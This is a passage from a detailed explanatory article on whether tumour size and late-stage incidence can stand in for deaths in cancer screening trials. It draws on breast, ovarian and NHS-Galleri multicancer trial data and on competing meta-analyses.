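The UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial ran from 1989 to 1996 and randomised 99,389 women aged 50 to 62. One arm got three annual mammograms and the other got a single mammogram after three years, the normal British interval. The main analysis covered women who had attended an initial screen that found no cancer. *Prediction of higher mortality reduction for the UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial* (van Ravesteyn, Heijnsdijk and colleagues, 2011) gives the results.

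| | Three-yearly (38,492 women) | Yearly (37,530 women) |
|---|---|---|
| In situ cancers | 40 | 52 |
| Invasive cancers up to 20 mm | 134 | 170 |
| Invasive cancers over 20 mm | 69 | 63 |
| Invasive cancers of unknown size | 5 | 2 |
| All cancers | 248 | 287 |
| Deaths from these cancers by the end of 2006 | 55 | 50 |

Tumours were significantly smaller with yearly screening, but lymph node status and grade did not differ significantly. In their 2002 report, the investigators used two prognostic indices to predict deaths. Both predicted fewer deaths with yearly screening, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

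One of the two was the Nottingham index, which may have been poorly suited to this purpose. Shrinking a tumour from 3 centimetres to 1 lowers the score by only 0.4, while one step in grade or lymph node status changes it by 1, so an intervention that mostly affects size will barely change the score. Researchers had also developed the index on patients whose cancers caused symptoms, and *Pathology characteristics that optimize outcome prediction of a breast screening trial* points out that nobody had validated it in a screened population.

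The results for actual deaths were published in 2008. The mortality ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.37), which is in the predicted direction. But the interval runs from 37% fewer deaths to 37% more, so almost any prediction would have been consistent with it.

The trial was too small to detect the likely effect of yearly screening. Its planners had expected a 25% reduction in deaths, but when van Ravesteyn and colleagues simulated the trial with a model of tumour growth, they got a reduction of 17%. They calculated that to detect an effect of that size reliably, a trial would have to invite about 945,000 women if it counted deaths, and 345,000 if it used predicted deaths. They also think the observed ratio is biased towards 1, because yearly screening brought more diagnoses forward into the trial period and the trial counted deaths only from cancers diagnosed in that period.

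No one has repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In a review for the European Commission, *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, Canelo-Aybar, Posso and colleagues (2021) found no other randomised trial and rated the overall certainty of the evidence as very low.

### Predicted and observed deaths in other trials

Other screening trials allow a better test. Moss and colleagues predicted deaths in the British Age trial, which randomised 160,921 women to yearly mammograms from about age 40 or to usual care. They faced a complication that the invented example ignores, which is that the screened arm had 8% more invasive cancers. Screening finds some cancers that would otherwise have been found only after the study period. Counting these extra cancers raises the predicted deaths in the screened arm and makes screening look worse than it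 is.

Moss and colleagues therefore counted each screen-detected cancer only in proportion to its chance of causing symptoms before follow-up ended. They assumed that a cancer visible on a mammogram takes a year on average to cause symptoms, because that figure made the number of cancers in the two arms roughly equal. A cancer found one year before the end of follow-up then counts as 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63 of a cancer. The correction raised the predicted reduction in deaths from 4% to 6% to 10% to 11%, depending on the index.

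In *Observed and Predicted Risk of Breast Cancer Death in Randomized Trials*, Autier, Boniol and colleagues (2016) compared predictions of this kind with the deaths that followed. They took the prediction for the Age trial from Moss and colleagues and calculated the others themselves.

| Trial | Predicted mortality ratio (95% confidence interval) | Observed mortality ratio (95% confidence interval) |
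|---|---|---|
| New York Health Insurance Plan, mammography | 0.98 (0.77–1.24) | 0.72 (0.56–0.94) |
| Swedish Two-County, mammography | 0.89 (0.75–1.05) | 0.73 (0.62–0.87) |
| British Age trial, mammography | 0.90 (0.80–1.01) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |
| American trial of sigmoidoscopy for bowel cancer | 0.76 (0.65–0.89) | 0.74 (0.63–0.87) |

The method worked well for bowel cancer, but in all three mammography trials, deaths fell by more than the method predicted from the tumours. In New York, the gap arose because similar cancers killed less often in the screened arm, which violates Prentice's criterion. Among women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, 47.5% died within seven years in the screened arm and 65% in the control arm.

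Autier and colleagues conclude that the trials overstated the benefit of screening. They suspect that women invited to screening got better treatment, or that doctors less often recorded breast cancer as the cause of their deaths. They think the New York investigators missed deaths among invited women who never attended. But the same gap would appear if the trials were right and the tumour categories too coarse. Within the 20 to 29 millimetre band, for example, tumours found by screening may be smaller than those women find themselves. Moss and colleagues expected such differences within categories to make predictions understate the benefit. The Two-County investigators never published fatality by tumour size separately for each arm, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

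The prediction also depends on which cancers the evaluator includes. The Two-County investigators used the same fatality data as Autier and colleagues but predicted a ratio of 0.76 instead of 0.89, because they included 312 cancers that doctors found when they finally screened the control group. Autier and colleagues object that the investigators did not mention adding them. There is a good case for including them, though, because screening the control group at the end makes the two groups' diagnoses more comparable.

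### Small tumours in American registry data

All of these trials had a control group. National programmes usually don't, which makes a change in tumour size much easier to misread. Welch, Prorok and colleagues (2016), in *Breast Cancer Tumor Size, Overdiagnosis, and Mammography Screening Effectiveness*, used American cancer registries to follow women aged 40 and over from 1975 to 2012, as mammography went from rare to routine. They reasoned that if screening works by catching tumours early, a rise in small tumours should lead to a fall in large ones.

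Small tumours, meaning in situ cancers and invasive ones under 2 centimetres, went from 36% of all breast cancers to 68%. This change in share makes screening look much more successful than the rates per 100,000 women do. The ASCO Post's *Mammography-Detected Small Breast Cancers May Represent Overdiagnosis* reports that the rate of small tumours rose from 82 to 244, an increase of 162, while the rate of large ones fell from 145 to 115, a decrease of 30. Welch and colleagues inferred that screening had caught 30 tumours per 100,000 women before they grew large, and that the other 132 were overdiagnosed.

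They also estimated how many deaths were prevented by having 30 fewer large tumours, using much the same calculation as Day and Duffy. At the fatality rates of the late 1970s, the decrease would have prevented about 12 deaths per 100,000 women. At the rates of 2000 to 2002, when treatment was better, it prevented about 8. Better treatment of large tumours prevented about 17. An evaluator who uses fatality rates from old studies will therefore overestimate how many lives early detection saves.

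The figure of 132 depends on the assumption that, without screening, the true rate of breast cancer would have stayed flat for over three decades. The registry cannot confirm this. Welch and colleagues assumed it because the rate of cancers that had already spread to distant organs at diagnosis was steady throughout. The Harvard radiologist Daniel Kopans (2016), in *New NEJM paper offers rehash on 'overdiagnosis'*, replied that invasive breast cancer in Connecticut had been rising by 1% a year since 1940, long before screening. On that view, a steady rate of metastatic cancer is evidence that screening works, because the rate would otherwise have gone up. The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging made the same objection in a press release on Newswise, *Welch et al Data in NEJM Reinforces That Mammography Detects Breast Cancers* (2016). Both organisations represent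 people who perform mammography, and both recommend it every year from age 40, but the objection is serious.

If underlying incidence grew by 1% a year, it would have risen by about 40% over 35 years. Applied to all tumours, that growth would have raised the rate of large ones from 145 to about 203 per 100,000. The observed 115 would then be a decrease of nearly 90, three times the decrease Welch and colleagues found, and the number overdiagnosed would drop from 132 to about 40 per 100,000. With growth of 0.25% a year, which Welch had assumed in an earlier paper, the number overdiagnosed would be about 110. Kopans goes further and denies that there is any overdiagnosis of invasive cancer. For that to be right, the 1% trend must have continued unchanged until 2012, and screening must have cancelled it out almost exactly in the figures for metastatic disease. Neither is impossible, but growth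 of 1% a year is no more certain than no growth.

Evidence from Denmark is closer to Welch's position. *Breast Cancer Screening in Denmark* (2017) found no reduction in advanced cancers with screening and estimated that one in three cancers diagnosed in women offered screening was overdiagnosed. Regional differences complicate the comparison.

### Rates per woman and shares of tumours

The two sides disagree about the baseline, but neither can rely on the share of small tumours, because its denominator is all detected tumours, and screening changes that number. If we add 100 harmless small cancers to the three-yearly arm of the invented example and change nothing else, the share of cancers with a poor outlook falls from 27% to 16% and the average tumour gets smaller, but the same number of women die. The number of poor-outlook cancers stays at 40 per 10,000 women, which correctly indicates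 no benefit. Predicted deaths err in the opposite direction from the share, rising from 33 to 38, because the method assigns a 5% fatality rate to cancers that would never have killed anyone.

The same pattern appears in real trials. The next table uses tumour counts from van Ravesteyn, Moss, Autier and their colleagues. "Large" means an invasive tumour of about 2 centimetres or more.

| Trial | Fall in large tumours as a share of invasive tumours of known size | Fall in large tumours per woman or woman-year | Fall in breast cancer deaths |
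|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trial | 20% (from 34% to 27%) | 6% | 7% |
| Age trial | 20% (from 54% to 43%) | 12% | 17% |
| Two-County | 38% (from 59% to 36%) | 23% | 27% |

In the Frequency and Two-County trials, the rate of large tumours came closer to the change in deaths. In the Age trial the share came slightly closer, but it exaggerated the fall in deaths in all three trials. Three trials are not many, and the mortality results of the first two are compatible with no effect. Part of the agreement may also be the artefact that Long and colleagues described, in which an arm with more large tumours by chance also has more deaths. But the rate has the further advantage that its errors are likely to understate the benefit of screening. It does not change when a tumour is found at 8 millimetres instead of 18, which may be why deaths fell slightly more than large tumours did in all three trials.

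For the rate to predict deaths, it has to include every large tumour in everyone randomised, whether found at screening, between screens or in a woman who never attended. MASAI's comparison of interval cancers over 2 centimetres leaves out large tumours found at screening. To test whether radiologists improve on the software, a trial would need the full count in two randomly assigned groups, one with radiologist review and one without. Without that comparison, the evaluator has to guess how many large tumours there would have been anyway, as Welch and Kopans did.

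## Stage at detection: the British ovarian screening trial and the pooled evidence

Doctors record a stage for nearly every kind of cancer, so evaluators can use stage as a surrogate in many screening programmes. Stage I cancer is confined to the organ where it started, and stage IV cancer has reached distant parts of the body. The usual surrogate is late-stage incidence, the rate of stage III and IV cancers per person. Using a rate per person avoids the problem with comparing shares of tumours.

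Stage at detection looked like an ideal surrogate for mortality in ovarian cancer. More than 90% of women diagnosed at stage I survive, while five-year survival is 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV, and most patients are diagnosed at one of these two late stages. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports the final results of the largest trial of screening for the disease, the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS). Screening changed the stage at which doctors found cancers but did not significantly reduce deaths. Researchers often cite the trial as proof that late-stage incidence is a poor surrogate, though its results support that conclusion less firmly than its reputation suggests.

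### An algorithm that followed each woman's trend

UKCTOCS recruited postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2001 and 2005. Of the 202,562 women in the final analysis, 50,625 had been randomly assigned to multimodal screening (a yearly blood test, followed by ultrasound if the result was worrying), 50,623 to yearly ultrasound, and 101,314 to no screening. Screening ended in 2011.

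The blood test measured CA125, a protein that most ovarian tumours produce. The simplest way to use the test is to investigate every woman whose level exceeds a fixed cutoff, but healthy women differ in how much CA125 they normally have. Suppose the cutoff is 35 units. A woman with yearly readings of 33, 36, 34 and 36 exceeds it twice, although her level has barely changed. Another with readings of 8, 9, 14 and 26 never exceeds it, although her level has nearly tripled in the last two years.

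The Risk of Ovarian Cancer Algorithm (ROCA) would pick out the second woman, because it compares each woman with her own earlier readings. It is a Bayesian method, which means that it starts from a background risk of ovarian cancer and updates it with each new result. A series of readings that fluctuates around a steady level lowers the estimated risk, and one that climbs as it would with a growing tumour raises it. The estimate then determined what happened next:

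- **Normal risk:** another blood test after a year.
- **Intermediate risk:** another blood test after three months.
- **Elevated risk:** another blood test and an ultrasound scan after six weeks.

A trial clinician then assessed women whose abnormal results persisted and referred them to hospital for further tests or surgery. UKCTOCS compared this whole procedure with no screening, so its results can't show how much the doctors improved on the algorithm.

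The procedure was good at finding cancer, and an evaluator who counted confirmed cancers would have called it a success. It detected 212 cancers and missed only 41 that were found within a year of a woman's last test. In *Next steps in the early detection of ovarian cancer*, Bast, Han and colleagues (2021) report that surgeons needed no more than two to four operations for each cancer they found.

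### Stage and deaths after 16 years

Menon and colleagues followed the women for a median of 16.3 years. The control group was twice the size of the multimodal group, so the table halves the control counts. The percentage changes come from the trial and allow for slight differences in follow-up.

| | No screening (halved) | Multimodal screening | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
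| Stage I | 106 | 155 | +47.2% (+19.7% to +81.1%) |
| Stage II | 36 | 42 | +15.9% (−20.7% to +69.4%) |
| Stage III | 255 | 242 | −4.4% (−18.0% to +11.4%) |
| Stage IV | 104 | 78 | −24.5% (−41.8% to −2.0%) |
| Stages III and IV together | 359 | 320 | −10.2% (−21.3% to +2.4%) |
| Deaths from ovarian or tubal cancer | 309 | 296 | −4% (−17% to +10%) |

The changes at stages I and IV were large and statistically significant. But half of the cancers in unscreened women were at stage III, where screening made little difference. Late-stage incidence therefore fell by only 10.2%, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

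The rise in stage I cancers also makes screening look more effective than it was. About 16 of the 49 additional cases were borderline tumours or rarer types that seldom kill at this stage. Among unscreened women, only 2 of 96 patients with stage I tumours of these types died of them, so finding more of them early could have saved few lives, if any.

Yearly ultrasound did not change the stage at which doctors found cancers. In that group, 291 women died of ovarian cancer, five fewer than in the multimodal group. If ultrasound had no effect on deaths, chance alone produced a larger drop than the one seen in the multimodal group.

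### How a shift in stage prevents deaths

The predicted-deaths method that Day and Duffy used for breast tumours also works with stage. With only two groups of cancers, it becomes

deaths = late cases × their fatality + early cases × their fatality

Suppose a control group has 100 late-stage cancers, 70% of them fatal, and 50 early-stage cancers, 10% of them fatal. Suppose also that screening moves 20 cases from late to early stage.

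| | Deaths from late-stage cancers | Deaths from early-stage cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 100 × 70% = 70 | 50 × 10% = 5 | 75 |
| Shifted cases take on early-stage fatality | 80 × 70% = 56 | 70 × 10% = 7 | 63 |
| Shifted cases keep their own fatality | 80 × 70% = 56 | 50 × 10% + 20 × 70% = 19 | 75 |

In the example, late-stage incidence falls by 20% whether or not the patients whose cancers shift to an early stage benefit, but deaths fall by 16% if they do and not at all if they don't. Shifted cancers can remain as deadly as before because they are what *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* calls "born to be bad", meaning so aggressive that early treatment doesn't stop them. The difference shows up later in the fatality of early-stage cancers, which stays at 10% if the shifted patients benefit and rises to 27% (19 of 70) if they don't. That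 rise would violate Prentice's criterion.

### Did the surrogate fail in UKCTOCS?

Menon and colleagues conclude that the fall in late-stage disease "was not sufficient to translate into lives saved" and that screening trials should keep deaths as their main outcome. (Menon owns shares in the company that holds the licence for ROCA, so this conclusion went against Menon's financial interest.) They suspect that the cancers that screening caught at an earlier stage had a poor outlook from the start. In support, they note that 14.8% of stage I patients in the multimodal group died, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

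Bast and colleagues suggest two biological explanations for the higher fatality. A rising CA125 level may identify tumours that have already spread, but too little to be seen, or tumours that resist standard chemotherapy. They also suggest that some early-stage patients may have received too little chemotherapy. If so, better treatment could make the same stage shift more useful.

The formula predicts about 283 deaths in the multimodal group if its cancers were as deadly, stage for stage, as those in the control group. This is 26 fewer than the 309 in the halved control group, or 8%. In fact 296 women died, 13 fewer than in the halved control group, so about half of the predicted benefit appeared. Most of the shortfall came from stage I, where 23 women died and the formula predicts 15. But these numbers are small, and a difference in stage I fatality as large as the one observed would arise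 by chance about one time in nine.

UKCTOCS was also too small to test such a modest prediction. If screening had cut deaths by 8%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant fall. Both the predicted fall and no effect lie well within the confidence interval for deaths. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024), which Menon co-authored, therefore concludes that UKCTOCS gives little evidence for or against the surrogate.

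On this view, late-stage incidence and deaths both changed little. The dramatic result was for stage IV alone, and Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) point out in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* that the investigators singled it out only after seeing the data. An evaluator who can choose which stage to report can often find one that improved.

The earlier data support the surrogate less well. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) lists results from about 11 years of follow-up. Late-stage incidence was then 17% lower in the multimodal group (interval 1% to 30% lower), and deaths were 15% lower, which was not statistically significant. Bast and colleagues report that one planned analysis of a subset of the women found a significant 20% fall in deaths. Anyone judging by late-stage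 incidence at that point would have concluded that screening worked.

Dilution explains part of the later decline. Of the 522 cancers in the multimodal group, 225 appeared more than a year after screening ended, when it could no longer do much to change their stage. Dilution makes a percentage reduction smaller without changing the number of deaths prevented. But the gap in deaths also narrowed, from about 20 at the end of 2014 to 13 in 2020. Either the early gap was partly chance, or screening had postponed some deaths without preventing them.

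The result shows that a barely significant fall in late-stage incidence was too weak a basis for a national programme, though it does not show that the surrogate is useless for ovarian cancer.

The way doctors followed up the algorithm's warnings may partly explain the limited stage shift. Bast and colleagues report that experts who reviewed 1,000 archived ultrasound examinations from UKCTOCS could identify the ovaries and fallopian tubes in only half. Menon and colleagues cite modelling that suggests most aggressive stage I tumours are only 0.4 to 1.3 centimetres across and therefore hard to see. They think clinicians could have intervened earlier when a woman's CA125 was rising but her scan looked normal. If they are right, a reassuring scan sometimes led doctors to delay when the algorithm had correctly detected a change. Nobody can tell from the trial how often this happened or whether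 earlier surgery would have saved lives.

### Three meta-analyses, three conclusions

A single trial cannot establish a trial-level association, so three research teams have pooled the trials that measured both late-stage incidence and deaths.

In April 2024, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, announced an analysis of 41 trials and concluded that late-stage incidence may be a suitable surrogate for some cancers but not others. IARC's *Q A Cancer screening metrics* (2024) describes a close relationship between late-stage incidence and deaths for lung, ovarian and breast cancer and an apparently weak one for bowel and prostate cancer. Dai, Georg Luebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Strong association between reduction of late-stage cancers and reduction of cancer-specific mortality*, pooled 33 trials and found a strong relationship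 for every cancer they reported separately. Five of the seven authors worked for GRAIL, the company whose blood test is on trial in England with late-stage incidence as the main outcome. Rebolj and colleagues then pooled 57 trials. They see potential in the surrogate but do not think it can reliably replace deaths for all cancers.

The table gives the correlation between screening's effect on late-stage incidence and its effect on deaths. A value of 1 means the trials lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Dai and colleagues reported squared correlations, so their column shows the square roots.

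| Cancer | IARC (41 trials) | Dai and colleagues (33 trials) | Rebolj and colleagues (57 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Breast | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Bowel | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Prostate | −0.69 | 0.99 | not given here |
| Ovary | 0.99 | not given here | not given here |
| All cancers | not given here | not given here | 0.69 |

The results agree only for lung cancer. For prostate cancer, two teams each analysed four trials. IARC found a strong negative correlation, while the other team found an almost perfect positive one. IARC's confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.81, so its four trials provide almost no information about the relationship.

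Rebolj and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to choices about definitions and timing. IARC tried to define late stage as stage III or IV for every cancer, but some of the benefit of breast screening probably comes from catching cancers before stage II, which this definition misses. Dai and colleagues used the latest available death counts, while IARC used earlier ones. When IARC repeated its analysis with later deaths, the two sets of results agreed better. Timing matters especially for prostate cancer, where men often live many years after diagnosis.

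A weak relationship may also be due more to the disease than to a flaw in the surrogate. Sasieni and colleagues simulated screening trials using rough fatality rates for six cancers. With those rates, the formula gives the expected fall in deaths if late-stage incidence falls by 20% and every patient shifted to an early stage has the early-stage fatality rate.

| Cancer | Late-stage fatality | Early-stage fatality | Early cases per late case | Predicted fall in deaths |
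|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 17% |
| Prostate | 28% | 4% | 3 | 12% |
| Ovary | 70% | 25% | 0.4 | 11% |
| Bowel | 65% | 20% | 1 | 11% |
| Breast | 40% | 10% | 2 | 10% |
| Liver | 95% | 85% | 0.75 | 1% |

Liver cancer is nearly as deadly at an early stage as at a late one, so earlier detection achieves little. In a screening trial in Qidong, China, late-stage liver cancer was 46% less common in the group that had more rounds of screening, but deaths were 1% higher. Fewer than 10% of patients in either group lived for two years. Rebolj and colleagues found that removing this trial raised the overall correlation from 0.69 to 0.78.

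Rebolj and colleagues tabulate 61 comparisons between a screened and a control group. In 20 of them, the surrogate, late-stage incidence, was significantly lower in the screened group. Deaths were also lower in 18 of these 20, and significantly lower in 10. Deaths were not lower in the other two, the Qidong trial and an American prostate trial.

That is a good record, but only 14 of the 57 trials reported late-stage incidence after screening had ended and before the main count of deaths, which is when a surrogate would be most useful. Most of the others measured the two outcomes at about the same time. The correlation was similar (0.74) in the trials with earlier measurements, but it is uncertain because there were so few of them.

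UKCTOCS appears in this record as a success for the surrogate because Rebolj and colleagues used its 11-year results, in which late-stage incidence and deaths had fallen by almost the same percentage.

### Chance errors that look like agreement

The correlation for ovarian cancer, 0.99, is the highest in the IARC analysis, even though the ovarian data include UKCTOCS, the trial that made many researchers distrust the surrogate. The correlation is based on four comparisons from three trials, and the two from UKCTOCS share a control group.

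One of the other trials, the American PLCO trial, shows how such a correlation can arise. Its screened group had 20% more late-stage ovarian cancers than the control group and 18% more deaths. Screening is unlikely to have caused late-stage cancers, and both confidence intervals include no effect. More probably, the screened group happened to include more women who would develop a deadly ovarian cancer, which raised both counts. A chance imbalance like this contributes to a correlation across trials because it worsens the surrogate and the final outcome together.

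Long and colleagues proved that this happens whenever late-stage cancers are deadlier than early ones in both groups of a trial. When they simulated screening with no effect at all, 94% of runs gave a significant association. They also simulated screening that cut late-stage incidence by 12.5% in every trial but prevented no deaths. The association was still significant in 86% of runs, even though the surrogate was worthless. Giving larger trials more weight would not have helped, because all the simulated trials were the same size.

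They then reexamined the ovarian trials by drawing, for each comparison, a region containing the pairs of true effects compatible with the data at 90% confidence. The regions for PLCO and the ultrasound arm of UKCTOCS included the possibility of no effect on either outcome. The region for the multimodal arm included the possibility of no effect on deaths. The remaining comparison, from a small British pilot trial, had only 9 deaths in the screened group and 18 in the control group. Four comparisons this uncertain cannot establish a relationship between the effects on the two outcomes, no matter how closely the estimates correlate.

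The slope of the ovarian line is a further warning sign. IARC estimated it at 1.15, meaning deaths fell by a larger percentage than late-stage cancers, which a shift in stage alone cannot explain. Even if no shifted patient died, deaths could fall by at most the same percentage as late-stage cancers, and the simulated fatality rates for ovarian cancer imply a slope of only about 0.56. The excess must come from chance or from some benefit of screening within each stage.

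Sasieni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about correlations by simulating trials. They modelled trials in which stage accounted for the whole effect of screening on deaths, and others in which screening reduced late-stage cancer without preventing any deaths. The average correlation across all cancers was 0.61 in the first case, 0.41 in the second, and 0.63 when screening had no effect on either outcome. The correlation of 0.69 that Rebolj and colleagues found therefore can't be used to judge whether the surrogate is valid. Brentnall, Duffy and Sasieni, who also co-wrote that earlier review, now think further meta-analyses of this kind are unlikely to be useful.

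The pooled trials can also be used to predict the effect on deaths, which is better evidence than the correlation. In one simulation by Long and colleagues, screening cut late-stage cancer by an average of 12.5% but did not reduce deaths. A fitted line has to pass through the average of the trials, so it would correctly predict no benefit for a typical trial, even though the average slope was 0.96, close to the 1 that might suggest an excellent surrogate. Sasieni and colleagues found the same pattern. For a 15% fall in late-stage cancer, the interval for the predicted effect on deaths usually excluded zero when the surrogate was valid and included zero when it was not.

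Averages across the real trials are therefore more persuasive than the correlation, because chance errors largely cancel out over so many of them. In the review by Rebolj and colleagues, screening reduced late-stage incidence by 13% on average (95% confidence interval 11% to 16%) and deaths by 12% (9% to 14%). If late-stage incidence were generally a worthless surrogate, deaths would not have fallen by nearly as much. But the average comes mostly from breast, bowel and lung screening, and it can hide individual failures such as the one in Qidong.

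### Checking whether shifted cancers become less deadly

Averages from past trials are a weak guide to a new kind of test. Many of the cancers that new blood tests look for have never been studied in a screening trial, as IARC's Hilary Robbins explained in The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* (2024). For these cancers, there are no past trial results relating stage to deaths.

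Sasieni and colleagues propose testing the assumptions behind the formula directly, starting with two checks that need only cancer registry data. As rough thresholds, they suggest that five-year fatality should be at least 30 percentage points higher for late-stage patients than for early-stage patients, and that late-stage cases should account for at least half of deaths from the cancer. Ovarian cancer passes easily. In the UKCTOCS control group, 91% of the women who died of it had been diagnosed at stage III or IV.

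Those checks cannot show whether a particular test mainly finds the deadlier cancers at each stage. To find out, researchers would apply the test to patients when they are diagnosed in the usual way, before treatment, and then compare survival within each stage between patients whose cancers the test detects and those whose cancers it misses. Sasieni and colleagues would rely on late-stage incidence alone if the death rate in the first group is less than 1.2 times the rate in the second. If the difference is larger, evaluators can predict deaths from both stage and test result.

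The thresholds are arbitrary, as Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge. Sasieni also has an interest in the question, as a paid adviser to GRAIL and lead statistician of the English trial of its test. But the comparison addresses the main doubt that UKCTOCS raised, which is whether tumours detectable through rising CA125 are deadlier than others at the same stage. It requires only one to several years of follow-up after diagnosis, and researchers can begin it before they randomise anyone to screening.

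## Stage at detection in a machine-learning blood test: the NHS-Galleri trial

NHS-Galleri, the English trial of GRAIL's blood test, is the first randomised trial of a test that screens for many cancers at once. Its main outcome was the rate of late-stage cancers. In September 2026 the investigators reported that the rate of stage III and IV cancers had not fallen. The rate of stage IV cancers alone was 14% lower, and people disagree about how much weight to give that result.

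### How the test works and why the investigators counted stages

Dying cells shed fragments of DNA into the blood. DNA carries methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. The pattern of tags differs between cancerous and healthy cells, and between organs. The Galleri test reads these patterns in a single blood sample. According to *The Terminator*, an article about the test, a machine-learning algorithm then classifies the fragments as coming from healthy or cancerous cells. If the test finds a cancer signal, it also predicts one or two organs where the cancer probably started. A positive result is not a diagnosis, so doctors still have to look for a tumour.

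*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 142,250 people aged 50 to 77. All gave blood when they joined, and the investigators invited them back one and two years later. The laboratory tested the samples of 71,122 people, chosen at random, and stored those of the other 71,128. Nurses contacted only people with a positive result and referred them to the usual hospital clinics for suspected cancer.

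The investigators chose late-stage incidence over deaths because they could measure it sooner. Their main analysis covered 12 types of cancer, including lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer, which together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. When they planned the trial, their simulations projected about 20% fewer late-stage cancers of these types.

### Results after three rounds of testing

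Doctors diagnosed one of the 12 cancer types at stage III or IV in 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group. For stage IV alone, the numbers were 342 and 397. The table gives the rate in the tested group divided by the rate in the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First round | Second round | Third round | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages III and IV together | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) |
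| Stage IV alone | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |

The interval for the main outcome excludes any reduction larger than 8%, so the planners' forecast of 20% was much too optimistic. Other forecasts were also too high. One model, described in epocrates' *Multi-cancer early detection test improves patient outcomes, study finds*, predicted that yearly testing would cut late-stage diagnoses by 49%. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* simulated a trial with three yearly tests and estimated a reduction of 6% to 23%, but only the low end of that range is still plausible.

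Widening the definition made no difference. The ratio was 1.05 when Sasieni and colleagues included every type of cancer that doctors routinely stage, and 1.04 when they also added fatal cancers of any stage.

A count by stage shows where the tested group's additional cancers were.

| Stage at diagnosis, 12 types | Tested group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
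| III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |

The stage IV figures differ slightly from those above because the investigators counted people with more than one cancer differently. The rise at stage III is statistically stronger than the fall at stage IV. If the test had no effect, a difference as large as the one at stage III would arise in about 1 in 250 trials, and one as large as the one at stage IV in about 1 in 20. Anyone who treats the fall as evidence of an effect therefore has to explain the rise too.

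### Why a first round can raise late-stage counts

The first round of any screening test finds a backlog of existing cancers, some already at stage III. Without the test, doctors would have diagnosed these a year or two later, so they add to the tested group's late-stage count immediately, while similar cancers in the control group are counted only when symptoms appear.

Suppose 100 people in each group would develop symptoms of late-stage cancer every year. Suppose also that a yearly test finds half of the following year's cases, all of them already at a late stage, and has no other effect.

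| Late-stage diagnoses | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total after 3 years | Year 4, no test | Total after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Tested group | 150 | 100 | 100 | 350 | 50 | 400 |

In year 1, the tested group has that year's 100 cases plus 50 that would otherwise have been diagnosed in year 2. In years 2 and 3, the previous test has already found 50 of the year's cases, but the new test finds 50 from the following year. The test changes only the dates of diagnosis, yet it looks harmful for three years. The excess disappears only after testing stops and the control group catches up.

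NHS-Galleri's figures fit this account fairly well. The combined ratio fell from 1.19 in the first round to 0.88 in the third, and chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in 35. The tested group still had more cancers in total at the end of follow-up, a median of 17 months after the third blood sample. Sasieni and colleagues think the test may find cancers further ahead of symptoms than they had assumed. According to the trial's website, the investigators will repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of data. If the test does find cancers that early, the ratio for stages III and IV should fall.

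For the same reason, judging the test only by its later rounds would be misleading. A late-stage cancer found a year early is counted in one round instead of the next. An evaluator who counts only the second and third rounds therefore credits the test with reducing late-stage cancers when some were just found earlier, in the first round. The fair comparison is the total number of late-stage cancers since randomisation, provided follow-up is long enough.

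### A move from stage IV to stage III

The combined measure has another weakness, which longer follow-up won't fix. If the test brings a diagnosis forward from stage IV to stage III, the patient still counts as one late-stage case. The change could matter a great deal to the patient, because doctors can sometimes cure stage III cancer, while stage IV cancer is usually fatal. *Evaluating the Safety Performance and Clinical Utility* (2026) cites an American model in which stage IV cancers made up 18% of diagnoses but 48% of cancer deaths within five years.

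Weighting each stage by its fatality, as Day and Duffy did for breast tumours, would account for the shift between stages. With invented fatality rates of 15% for stages I and II, 50% for stage III and 80% for stage IV, the second table gives 550 predicted deaths in the tested group and 543 in the control group. The tested group's 53 fewer stage IV cancers reduce its predicted deaths, but its 161 additional cancers at earlier stages slightly more than offset the reduction.

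The comparison depends on what those additional cancers are. The tested group had 108 more staged cancers overall. If the control group has 108 similar cancers not yet diagnosed, and these prove as deadly as its other cancers, its predicted deaths rise to 590, making predicted deaths 7% lower with testing. If many of the 108 are overdiagnosed, both 550 and 590 are too high.

Sasieni and colleagues consider overdiagnosis unlikely, citing earlier studies in which cancer patients with a positive Galleri result survived about as long as the average patient, even when their cancers were at an early stage. This is weak evidence against overdiagnosis, because doctors had already found those patients' cancers without the test. It does offer some reassurance about a different concern, that the test picks out tumours too aggressive for early treatment to help.

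The calculation also assumes that a cancer found at stage III instead of stage IV is as curable as other stage III cancers. This assumption was in doubt in the British ovarian trial too.

### The dispute over which stages count

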